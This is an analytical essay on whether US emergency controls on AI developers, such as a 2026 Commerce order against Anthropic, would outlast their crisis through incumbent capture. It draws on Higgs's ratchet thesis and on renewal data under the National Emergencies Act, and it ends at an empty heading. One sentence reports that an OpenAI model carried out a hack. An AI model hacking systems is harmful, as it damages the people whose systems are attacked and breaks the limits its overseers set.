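# Incumbent capture and the persistence of emergency controls on AI developers

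## What emergency controls on AI developers are, and what capture means

An emergency control on AI developers is a restriction that a government imposes quickly in response to a declared or perceived crisis and justifies as temporary. The United States imposed one on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from giving any foreign national access to its two newest systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the country, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The department lifted the controls about three weeks later, according to the German broadcaster DW.

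A restriction that lasts three weeks does little lasting harm to competition. A broad restriction is a harder case. Suppose AI systems have taken over much of the work of designing and improving AI systems ("automated AI research"), and a government, fearing that nobody can follow the pace, orders developers to stop or slow down. Firms that the order holds back will later want it lifted. An incumbent, meaning a firm already established in the market when the control arrives, may be less sure, because the order may also hold back entrants, the firms that would join the market if they could do so profitably. A security agency may want to keep the order because it has got used to seeing every new model early, and so may a licensing body set up to run the control, which would close if the control ended.

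The economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known case that government power grows in a crisis and shrinks only partly afterwards, a pattern called the ratchet effect. In the argument about AI, emergency controls would also persist because particular organisations would gain from them and work to keep them.

Part of that worry is called regulatory capture, the steering of a public rule or body toward a private group's interests and away from the public purpose. A company that profits from a rule has not captured it if the rule still does what the public needs, even if the company lobbied for it. A security agency that keeps a control to protect its own access or budget is acting out of institutional self-interest. This could affect an entrant in the same way, but it is not capture in the strict sense because the agency is not a private group.

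### Four forms a control could take

A government could restrain automated AI research by limiting the computing power that goes into it, the research itself, the spread of its findings, or the release of the finished model.

A cap on computing power is the easiest of these to state as a number, since engineers can count the operations used to train a model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, points toward such a cap. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, set bounds on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models", meaning the most capable models of their time, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes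 halting dangerous advances while leaving today's safe applications in use. The halt would end when development can go ahead without catastrophic risk, rather than on a fixed date, so somebody would have to judge when that condition has been met. A cap also tends to freeze the ranking of firms, because a company that trained a large model before the cap keeps it unless the government orders a recall, while a newcomer is not allowed to build its equal.

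Under a licensing regime, nobody may carry on an activity until a public body has given permission. Applied to automated research, a developer would need a licence before letting AI systems design experiments, write training code and act on the results without a person approving the steps. The SAFE draft comes close to this without using the word "licence". It would let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight" at specified levels, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Licensing would be hard to enforce because regulators cannot see research done inside a company, on machines that also do other work. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has therefore made a more modest proposal that firms be required to tell the government what part AI plays in developing their new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms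 to disclose how they use AI*). Disclosure would not itself restrict automated research, but a licensing regime would be hard to run without it.

Secrecy over results would let research continue but stop its findings from spreading. A government might classify a training method that speeds up AI research, or forbid its publication. Firms that already know the method would keep using it, while universities and new entrants would have to rediscover it. A secrecy rule could also end the release of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them. Of the four forms of control, this one is the hardest for outsiders to challenge later because they cannot see what is being withheld.

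A veto on release lets officials stop a finished model from reaching users. The June directive against Anthropic worked as one. In July, after an OpenAI model had carried out a hack, House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A release veto leaves a gap for automated research, because a company that may not sell a model can still use it in-house to build the next one, and customers and rivals cannot see the lead it gains. The SAFE draft tries to close this gap by having government evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release.

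### Why a control may outlast its crisis

An emergency control may persist because the danger does. If, two years after the emergency began, AI systems could still outpace anyone's ability to check them, then a restriction that remains in place is serving its purpose, and calling it a ratchet would be a mistake.

An emergency control may also stay in place even if no one profits from it, because nobody gets round to ending it. Repeal takes up legislative time, and officials risk little by leaving a restriction alone but could be blamed if they lift it and something then goes wrong.

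A control may also stay in place because someone benefits from it and acts to protect that benefit. Only this explanation supports the claim about incumbents and agencies. From the outside it can look exactly like the first, because a firm will talk about danger whether it is frightened or wants to keep its rivals out.

One way to judge whether private gain keeps a control in place is to ask whether the control would survive if its beneficiaries lost that gain. Suppose four companies hold the only licences to run automated research, and all four oppose repeal, citing the risk. Then suppose any competent applicant can get a licence within a month, at public expense, while the danger stays the same. Private gain was keeping the licence requirement in place if support for it now fades and it lapses, but not if the four companies still defend it and the legislature still keeps it.

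A control that passes this test might still be surviving through neglect. Forcing a decision would reveal this, for instance through a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless somebody renews it. Nobody can run the test cleanly either, so in practice one can only approximate it by checking whether a firm's view of a rule shifts when its market position shifts, or whether people who gain nothing from the rule, such as academic scientists, judge the danger the same way. The second comparison is harder with AI because the people who know most about the newest models work for the incumbents or for the agencies that test those models.

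Failing the test also does not prove that a control is useless. Members of the public each have a small stake in safety and seldom organise around it, so the only steady lobby for a sound rule may be the firms that happen to profit from it. The test identifies what keeps a control in place, and much of the disagreement over capture comes from confusing that with whether the control deserves to stay.

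### Two directions of capture

Capture can lead to rules that exclude rivals, typically through a barrier to entry, which is a cost or prohibition that entrants face but incumbents don't, or a cost that incumbents have already paid. Capture can also weaken rules. Regulated firms get a rule too weak to constrain anyone, then point to it when someone asks for a stricter one.

The two directions lead to opposite expectations about what incumbents do after a crisis. If they mainly want to exclude competitors, they can be expected to defend the control. If they mainly want freedom from control, they can be expected to be the first to seek its removal, and the likelier failure is that the restriction ends before the danger does. A single firm may also want both: a loose rule for its own work and a strict one for its competitors' work, or a loose rule now and a strict one once it has paid to comply.

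### What is in force in the United States in December 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 sets up a classified process for measuring AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help pick those partners. The order sets binding deadlines and tasks for federal agencies but does not require developers to take part, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline.

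The order is also known for ruling out licences, but section 3(c) provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies keep the powers they hold from elsewhere, and section 5(a) expressly preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a power from outside the order against Anthropic. DW reported that the government later asked OpenAI to confine its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and a company that has just seen a rival's products become unavailable may not feel free to refuse. Hashim and colleagues describe a pending bill, which would require approval before release, as a formal version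 of what the administration already does.

The order's drafting history offers some evidence of pressure to weaken it. Before the May draft, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but both the draft and the final text disclaimed licensing, as Tech Policy Press noted. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, the review window shrank from 90 days to 30 before the president would sign. The law firm Pillsbury mentions reports that the White House edited the order to meet industry concerns. This evidence is consistent with capture, but it is equally consistent with the president favoring light oversight without industry persuasion, as he may have, since the order opens by denouncing "overly burdensome regulation".

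There are signs of the other direction too. In August the White House took OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others through its framework for evaluating models, but declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune (2026), objected to "secret, voluntary rules". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy as well. In September a coalition asked the president to release the text (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Firms that have read the framework can prepare for it better than firms that have to guess what it contains. They have this advantage even if national security was the only motive for secrecy, which is possible.

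The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is weaker in law than the order because it creates no legal duty. Trump, who called it "morally binding", signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

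In early December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they are to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, with a board committee review as an aim. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

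Two features of the accord bear on capture. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the text, quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, allows that in time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Six large firms could thus draft, as a voluntary code, the terms that every later entrant must meet by law. Nobody has shown that they intend this. (Whether rivals may agree on a slower pace of development without breaching antitrust law is a separate dispute.)

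State laws impose the standing duties written specifically for frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Neither law is an emergency control, and neither requires developers to get permission to train or release a model. Because of the revenue threshold, the main costs fall on incumbents and spare most entrants, which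 is the opposite of what one would expect from a rule written to keep entrants out.

Congress has not enacted any of the three main frontier AI bills before it, SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER. All three would give the government power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures, including most of the ordinary system for judging a developer's safety, would not take effect for 18 months.

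## The ratchet thesis and how well the evidence supports it

The fullest statement of the ratchet thesis is Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (2012), a history of American government first published in 1987. Higgs describes each crisis in five stages. In normal times, government grows at a steady pace. A war or depression then sets off a sudden expansion. Government stays near its new peak while the crisis lasts, a stage Higgs calls maturity. When the crisis passes, government shrinks, often greatly, but remains larger than it would have been without the crisis. Normal growth then resumes from that level.

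Testing for a ratchet means comparing the size of government after a crisis with its pre-crisis trend rather than its pre-crisis level. Let G(t) be the size of government in year t, and let G*(t) be the size it would have reached if its pre-crisis growth had continued. A ratchet requires G(t) > G*(t) at the end of the retrenchment and indefinitely afterwards. If G later drifts back to G*, the crisis raised the size of government only temporarily. Nobody can observe G*, and most disputes over the evidence are about how to estimate it.

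### Authority, spending and belief

Higgs distinguishes between a government doing more of what it already did and a government taking on new powers. Expanding an army by hiring soldiers at market wages costs more but gives the state no new authority over anyone, while expanding it by conscription extends the state's authority even if it costs less. His thesis is mainly about the scope of government's authority over economic decisions.

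He also offers a reason why governments use compulsion in a crisis. If a government paid market prices for everything it needed, the tax bill would show the public what the policy cost, and support would fall. Conscription, price controls and priority orders shift the cost onto draftees, suppliers and customers, and no budget records it. An emergency control on AI developers would work in much the same way. An order to stop training a model would cost the Treasury almost nothing, while developers, investors and would-be users would bear the loss, so a ratchet made of such orders would hardly appear in spending figures.

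One explanation for the incomplete retrenchment is that agencies and their clients defend what they gained in the crisis. The AI argument relies on this explanation. Higgs thinks it has merit but doubts that it is enough, because it does not explain why courts came to read the Constitution differently. Also, when a rule visibly benefits a narrow group, an ambitious politician could build a reputation by attacking it, so if none does, most voters probably don't mind the rule much.

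His own explanation adds a change in belief. People live under the controls and find that the predicted disasters do not happen. Elections go ahead and newspapers stay in private hands. Officials get better at running the controls, some citizens build careers around them, and few people learn how to make the market alternative work. On this account, a restriction on automated AI research could outlive the danger even if no company or agency gained from it, because the public had got used to it.

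Belief also decides whether a crisis expands government at all. During the depression of 1893 to 1896, unemployment reached 18 percent and jobless men marched on Washington to demand relief. President Grover Cleveland refused it, kept the dollar on gold and resisted an income tax. Higgs attributes this restraint to the classical liberalism of Cleveland and his allies. Accounting for belief makes the thesis more accurate as history but harder to refute, because growth after a crisis supports it and any lack of growth can be explained by ideology. The explanation avoids being circular only if historians can use speeches and papers to establish what people believed, independently of what the government later did.

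### A wartime statute revived in 1933

The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 gave the president power to regulate or prohibit dealings in gold and foreign exchange. Woodrow Wilson used it to ban gold exports without a licence from the Federal Reserve and the Treasury. The export ban ended after the war, but the statute remained in force. On 6 March 1933, two days after taking office, Franklin Roosevelt invoked it to close the country's banks, although the United States was at peace. Congress ratified the closure three days later and extended the power to peacetime emergencies. Roosevelt's proclamation began a series of measures that took the country off the gold standard for good.

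Roosevelt relied on Wilson's 1917 statute by name, so the legal link is a matter of record. Higgs also offers a hypothesis about opinion. Cleveland had suffered politically for defending gold in the 1890s, and Higgs suggests that influential people gave it up more easily in 1933 because they had already lived with gold controls during the war. He may be right, but thousands of banks had failed by then, which could have changed minds even without the wartime controls.

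Other wartime measures came back in the same way. Higgs traces the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which lent to banks and businesses in the Depression, to the War Finance Corporation of 1918. Also in 1918, the War Labor Board endorsed workers' right to organise and bargain collectively. Congress wrote nearly the same rights into the National Industrial Recovery Act in 1933 and, after the Supreme Court struck down that law, into the National Labor Relations Act. In each case, a later government reused the design after the original control or agency had gone. By that standard, the Commerce Department's short-lived order against Anthropic could be an important precedent.

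### The displacement effect

The idea is older than Higgs. *The Growth of the Federal Government in the 1920s* (Holcombe 1996) credits it to the British economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman, whose study of British public spending appeared in 1961. They argued that voters have a rough idea of how much tax is tolerable, which holds spending down in peacetime. During a war, people accept taxes they would have rejected before. By the time the war ends they are used to paying them, so the government can keep much of the revenue and spend it on something else. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect.

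The American income tax roughly followed this pattern. Its top rate rose from 7 percent in 1913 to 77 percent during the First World War, and the cuts of the 1920s lowered it only to 25 percent, as Holcombe notes. Budget data are a fair test of the displacement effect, which is a claim about taxes and spending, but only a partial test of Higgs's thesis.

### Tests on American spending

Holcombe's figures for the 1920s support the ratchet thesis less well than they first appear to. Excluding defence, veterans' benefits and interest, federal spending per head in 1990 dollars was about $23 in 1916, $518 in 1918 and $70 in 1924. It settled at three times its pre-war level, much as the thesis predicts. But if civilian programmes had taken up the higher level of spending that the war made possible, spending on them should have risen as military spending fell. Instead it rose sharply during the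 war and then fell by 86 percent. It also grew by 27 percent between 1924 and 1929, in years of peace and prosperity, before the Depression affected the budget.

Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, formally tested for ratchets in federal spending since 1800. The raw data appear to show four, at the Civil War, the two world wars and the Great Depression. He then adjusted for war-related spending and for serial correlation, the tendency of each year's figure to resemble the last, which can make a temporary shock look permanent. Only the ratchets at the First World War and the Depression remained, and both were close to a large rise in the underlying growth rate early in the twentieth century. He concluded that this faster trend was what needed explaining, and that his results cast doubt on the ratchet thesis.

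Losing the Second World War as supporting evidence hurts the thesis, since it is one of Higgs's main cases. The steeper trend after 1914 is less damaging than it looks, because Higgs holds that crises also make government grow faster in the calm years that follow. The Civil War, however, raised federal spending without making it grow faster afterward. Spending per head was about $80 in both 1870 and 1895. A series with so few large crises cannot show whether the First World War caused the new trend or only coincided with it.

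### The choice of trend line

Suppose a government spends 100 before a crisis and 130 ten years later. If spending had been growing at 2 percent a year before the crisis, that trend would have brought it to 122, so there is a ratchet. At 3 percent, the trend would have brought it to 134, and there is no ratchet. An analyst can get either rate by changing the year the trend line starts.

An exchange about Sweden depended on this choice. The economist Tyler Cowen had argued that Sweden stayed out of both world wars, had a fairly mild depression and still ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world. Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2014), replied that Sweden had spent heavily on staying out. The Second World War raised the government's share of national output by 25 percentage points in Sweden, compared with 35 in the United States. Cowen answered that Swedish spending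 had then returned to its long-run trend, which contradicts Higgs. Caplan thought the trend had steepened in the 1930s, and a reader asked how anyone could know where to start the steeper line. Higgs complained that the discussion had little to do with what he had written. His complaint had some basis, because a share of national output measures the size of government but not its scope.

Institutional economists, who study how law shapes markets, have a more basic objection. Higgs treats the market as normal and government command as an intrusion, but markets already depend on commands, because courts enforce contracts and police protect property. A law that strengthens unions moves power from employers to workers, and whether government has grown or only changed whom it protects depends on which arrangement one takes as natural. Similarly, a government that imposes no controls on AI still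 decides through its liability law who pays when a model does harm. The objection leaves the history of the 1917 statute intact, but it means that two people could agree on every fact in *Crisis and Leviathan* and still disagree about how much ratcheting it contains.

### Tests across countries

Any single country has few crises to study, so comparing many countries provides more evidence. Bjørnskov and Rode (2019), in *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, followed 69 countries through the growth crises of 1975 to 2015. Government size and regulation rose more after a crisis when the left was in power. They also found "some evidence" that certain crisis policies become permanent whichever side governs next. This is a weaker claim than in their earlier working paper, *And Yet It Grows* (2016), which used 68 countries up to 2010 and reported "clear evidence" of ratchets in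 all policy areas.

According to a summary of *And Yet It Grows* (2017), right-wing governments mostly refrained from adding regulation in a crisis but did not remove what their predecessors had added, and rollback seemed possible only in long periods of growth. Bjørnskov and Rode suggest lobbying by interest groups as one reason for this pattern. National totals cannot confirm that, because they do not record who lobbied for what. Their test also measures the ideology of the party in office, whereas Higgs uses "ideology" to mean the beliefs of the public and its opinion leaders.

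Jamie Bologna and Andrew Young got weaker and less stable results when they looked for changes in government five and ten years after crises in 70 countries from 1966 to 2010. Their working paper, *Crises and Government* (2014), linked banking crises to smaller government and foreign debt crises to larger government. In the journal version, *Crises and government* (2016), most effects were statistically insignificant, though less regulation followed inflation and currency crises over ten years. A later book chapter, *Crises and government* (2018), links currency crises to larger government, and more so after ten years than after five. The last two results do not strictly conflict, because a country could spend more and regulate less at once. But the types of crisis that matter change from version to version, so the finding for any one type does not deserve much confidence.

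Some economists expect the opposite of a ratchet, because they think a crisis exposes bad rules and breaks the deadlock that protected them. Duval, Furceri and Miethe (2018) tested this in *The Needle in the Haystack*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, using major reforms in 26 advanced economies over four decades. The reforms concerned job protection for regular and temporary workers, unemployment benefits, and the regulation of network industries. Because results can depend on the choice of explanatory variables, Duval and colleagues averaged over a very large number of combinations. A 10-percentage-point rise in unemployment was associated with an increase of about 5 points in the probability of a major reform of regular workers' job protection. That increase is roughly twice the average probability in the sample.

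The detailed results are less favourable to the idea that crises free up markets. The finding rests on unemployment and deep recessions, while a separate indicator for an open economic crisis had almost no explanatory power in any of the four areas. The network industries are closest to the AI case because their rules can decide who may enter a market. In those industries, the evidence for an effect of unemployment was weak, and the strongest predictors of reform were strict existing rules and reforms in other countries. If the same holds for AI, a government might be more likely to drop a control because a foreign government had dropped its own than because of domestic events.

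Gokmen, Onorato and colleagues (2019), in *Policies in Hard Times*, disagree with the IMF paper about the main effect. They used seven measures of market reform, covering trade, farming, telecoms and electricity, banking and other finance, in 70 countries from 1973 to 2006. In the five years from the start of a financial crisis, democracies neither opened nor closed their economies. Autocracies reversed reforms in several sectors, and Gokmen and colleagues think this was because rulers who feared overthrow were trying to please vested economic interests. This is the cross-country result closest to the claim that insiders gain from a crisis, but it concerns autocracies, and the bargain between rulers and vested interests is inferred. Gokmen and colleagues also cite Jihad Dagher's study of ten financial crises, in which regulation tended to loosen in the boom and tighten after the crash, a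 cycle in which the tightening does not last.

### Newer applications

The institute that publishes the current edition of Higgs's book also publishes *The Independent Review*, which ran a symposium on the ratchet in 2025. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) introduces the symposium's four papers and restates the case for looking at scope as well as scale. It notes that the Federal Register, where American agencies publish their rules, grew from about 9,500 pages in 1950 to 90,402 in 2023. A page count cannot show how much of that growth began in a crisis.

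One of the papers, on nuclear weapons, extends the model to overlapping crises. Yonk and Stamm's *The China Ratchet* extends it to two rival countries. Each side's expansion serves as the other's emergency, so neither gets the calm in which retrenchment normally happens. The paper applies this to US-China relations since the 1970s. The argument also bears on AI, where the rivalry could work either way. Fear of China might keep secrecy rules and export controls in place, or it might equally lead Washington to lift a cap on computing power before the danger had passed.

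Denkyirah and March examine Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines to market. According to Hall and Yonk's summary, the federal government kept paying for vaccine production after the emergency ended and public use had dropped sharply. But the virus was still circulating, so continued spending does not by itself amount to a ratchet. According to a 2026 commentary from North Dakota State University, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a severe critic of Warp Speed, has been using authority that the programme built up. On this account, as with the 1917 statute, a power outlived its purpose and passed to someone with quite different aims. The example is open to dispute, because health secretaries could appoint and remove vaccine advisers long before the pandemic.

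Mikayla Novak's contribution is the closest to the argument about AI firms. In Hall and Yonk's account, she describes people who combine self-interest with moral argument to entrench privileges they gained in a crisis. That would fit a company that defends a licence requirement on safety grounds, though one can't tell from the theory whether the company is sincere.

*Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect*, which was not part of the symposium, measures rules directly, using counts of regulatory restrictions in American states. It finds that restrictions related to Covid-19 grew by 0.41 percent between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72 percent between 2020 and 2021, mostly in Democratic states. Restrictions are much closer than spending to what Higgs had in mind. But the pandemic was still going on in 2021, so the figures show an expansion but not whether the states later withdrew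 the rules.

### From national totals to a single control

A ratchet in the total size of government is weak evidence about whether any particular program or control lasted. Holcombe points out that Roosevelt abolished the Civilian Conservation Corps, the Works Progress Administration and the National Youth Administration, all of which he had created to fight the Depression. The federal government still came out of the period larger. Most emergency controls could therefore end on time while government as a whole ratcheted upward. Conversely, a licensing regime for a handful of AI developers could last for decades without visibly moving a national index of regulation, let alone a budget.

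The cross-country tests deal with recessions, inflation, defaults and bank failures. A recession makes a costly rule harder to defend, which is one reason to expect liberalisation, whereas a crisis over dangerous AI would make restrictions look wiser. The findings of Duval and colleagues also concern the removal of old rules, most of them unrelated to the crisis at hand, so they cannot show how long rules introduced in response to a crisis last.

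The historical cases are more useful here because they follow particular powers. They suggest asking whether an AI control ends and whether the legal authority behind it ends too. Commerce, for example, withdrew its order against Anthropic but kept the power to issue another. Answering either question for more than a few cases requires a record of when officials kept or dropped each power. American law produces such a record because a declared national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

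## How emergency powers are renewed year after year

The yearly deadline comes from the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Before it, an emergency lasted until a president chose to end it, and several had been left in force. In the early 1970s Senator Charles Mathias discovered that the emergency Harry Truman declared in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, was still in force and that the government was using it to fight in Vietnam. A special Senate committee then found three more, which Becky Little, writing for History.com, identifies as two declared by Richard Nixon and Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. Any one of the four, even the banking emergency forty years after the banks reopened, gave the president access to all the emergency laws, more than 470 by Padhi's (2017) count in *Emergencies Without End*.

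### The steps of the Act

The Act cancelled the powers from the four old emergencies, with effect two years later, and set out a procedure for new emergencies. The president declares an emergency, publishes the declaration in the Federal Register and names the statutes whose powers he intends to use. The declaration activates powers that Congress has already written into law. In 2019 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, counted 136 of these powers, 96 of which needed only the president's signature on the declaration.

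The Act does not define an emergency. An earlier draft defined it broadly, but a Senate committee removed the definition because it feared the wording might give the president extra authority. The committee expected the individual emergency statutes to specify when a president could use them, but most do not, according to Goitein (2024) in *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers*, her testimony to the Senate as head of the Brennan Center's national security programme.

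An emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the preceding 90 days and informs Congress. He can renew it any number of times. To stop presidents from renewing out of habit, the Act required each house of Congress to meet every six months and consider a vote on ending the emergency. It also let Congress end an emergency at any time by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in both houses but no presidential signature.

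Neither check has worked as Congress intended. Goitein estimates that Congress should have held more than 90 of the six-monthly reviews by 2024, but Padhi found in 2017 that it had never held one.

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about the House of Representatives overruling an executive branch decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not undo an executive decision by a vote that bypassed the president. The same reasoning applied to the Act, so in 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. With every member voting, 51 senators and 218 representatives could have ended an emergency under the original Act. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290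 representatives, so a president can now keep an emergency going with the support of only 34 senators.

In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Trump vetoed both resolutions, and both attempts to override him failed. In 2023 Congress voted to end the Covid-19 emergency and Joe Biden signed the resolution, but he had already promised to end that emergency the following month.

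### How many emergencies end

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. It marks 38 as ended or lapsed and 53 as still running. The count of 53 may be slightly high, because six of those declarations were due for renewal but have no renewal notice of their own in the list, and at least one of the six modified an older order.

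The 38 emergencies that ended had lasted 6.4 years on average, and half ended within about three years. (In 2019 the Brennan Center reported an average of 9.6 years for ended emergencies, but the dates in its current list do not produce that figure.) The 53 still running had an average age of nearly 12 years, and 24 were more than ten years old. The average for ended emergencies is a poor forecast of how long a new one will last, because it leaves out the most durable emergencies, which are still running.

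Renewing an emergency has become routine paperwork. On 24 March 2026 the White House extended four emergencies, over South Sudan, malicious hacking, Russia and the American trade deficit. Missing the deadline does not seem to matter much. The Brennan Center notes that an emergency declared in 1995 over Iranian oil technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late. The government carried on and has renewed the emergency every year since.

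### Expected life at a constant renewal rate

Suppose the president renews a power each year with probability r, however old it is. The power is certain to last its first year. It lasts a second year with probability r, a third with probability r², and so on, so its expected life in years is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r).

At r = 0.5 a power lasts 2 years on average, and at r = 0.95 it lasts 20. Near the top of the range, a small increase in r makes the average much longer, from 10 years at 0.90 to 100 years at 0.99.

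The list gives an estimate of r if each anniversary that an emergency outlasted counts as a renewal and each ending counts as a failure to renew. There are about 810 renewals and 38 endings, so r is about 810/848, or 0.955, and the expected life is about 22 years. The estimate is reasonably accurate over long periods. It predicts that 63 percent of emergencies will reach their tenth anniversary, and of the 56 declared early enough to have done so, 34 did, or 61 percent.

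An emergency is more likely to end in its first year than in later years. Of the 88 emergencies declared long enough ago to have reached a first anniversary, 11, or about one in eight, had ended by then. After that, between 3 and 4 percent of the remaining emergencies end each year. The table shows how much these results depend on which cases are included.

| Emergencies counted | Renewals | Endings | r | Expected life |
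|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 91 | about 810 | 38 | 0.955 | 22 years |
| All 91, treating five that a new order replaced as continuing | about 810 | 33 | 0.961 | 26 years |
| Those that outlasted their first anniversary | about 730 | 27 | 0.964 | 28 more years |
| Hurricane Katrina, swine flu, the 2019 border emergency and Covid-19 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 years |

The second row is included because some emergencies ended only on paper. In November 1994, Bill Clinton replaced a four-year-old emergency over chemical and biological weapons with a broader one on weapons of mass destruction, which is still in effect.

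Other emergencies did end, but a president can restore one just by signing a new declaration. Biden ended emergencies over the southern border and the International Criminal Court in 2021, and Trump declared both again in 2025. A 2020 emergency over foreign equipment in the power grid lapsed when nobody renewed it, and the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) declared a new one on the same subject in August.

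The last row rests on four cases, so 0.5 is a very rough figure. Trump first renewed his newer emergencies over energy and the border in January 2026, and including them would raise the figure to 0.6. Even so, the gap between 0.5 and 0.955 is large enough to matter. An average over all 91 would combine domestic crises, which presidents mostly let end, with foreign sanctions, which they mostly keep.

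The renewal rate r, however it is defined, cannot show why a president renewed an emergency. A renewal notice looks the same whether the danger persists, nobody has thought about it, or somebody benefits. The list contains no evidence that companies lobbied for renewals, and lobbying is hardly needed to explain the high rate, because renewing requires only one official's signature, while ending an emergency requires finding out what has come to depend on it.

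### The Iran emergency of 1979

Much has come to depend on the oldest emergency on the list. On 4 November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Ten days later President Jimmy Carter declared this emergency and froze all Iranian government property in the United States. He acted under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president block transactions to meet an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. In April 1980 he declared a second emergency and banned more dealings with Iran.

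The two governments settled the crisis on 19 January 1981, in agreements that Algeria had brokered. Iran would release the hostages, the United States would unfreeze the assets, and a tribunal would arbitrate claims on both sides. Carter lifted the 1980 bans the same day, and as far as the Brennan Center can tell, nobody ever renewed the emergency that authorized them. The 1979 emergency stayed in force because the president needed it to carry out the agreements. That meant transferring property and disposing of claims for years afterwards, using powers that IEEPA grants only during a declared emergency.

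Eight presidents have now renewed Carter's 1979 emergency declaration, 47 times in all. A Congressional Research Service report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2019) found it still in effect "largely to provide a legal basis" for settling who owned the overthrown Shah's assets. But a prosecution that same month also relied on it, and a court sentenced an Australian man to 24 months in prison for exporting aircraft parts to Iran without a licence. Padhi describes the 1979 emergency and the 1995 oil emergency together as the basis for many of the American sanctions on Iran. Presidents have made most of the expansions under the 1995 emergency, including orders in 2010, 2012, 2018, 2020 and February 2026.

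The latest renewal, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), is dated 3 November. It gives two reasons, that relations "have not yet normalized" and that the process of carrying out the 1981 agreements is "ongoing". The first understated how bad relations were. The United States was in open conflict with Iran, and later that month PBS News' *Iranians feel the pain of the U.S. military blockade* (2026) described power cuts and a collapsing currency. The president could have cited the conflict or the blockade as a current reason for an emergency, but the notice mentions neither.

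The 1979 Iran emergency is limited evidence of a ratchet. It outlasted the hostage crisis, which ended after 444 days, but hostility between the two countries never ended, and a government without the 1979 emergency would probably have declared another, as Clinton did in 1995. The case is better evidence that once property claims, licences and prosecutions rest on an emergency, ending it requires a plan for each of them, and an official who lacks such a plan will renew it. The same could happen to a control on AI developers if, for example, companies had accepted settlements or taken out licences under it.

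### From emergency order to statute

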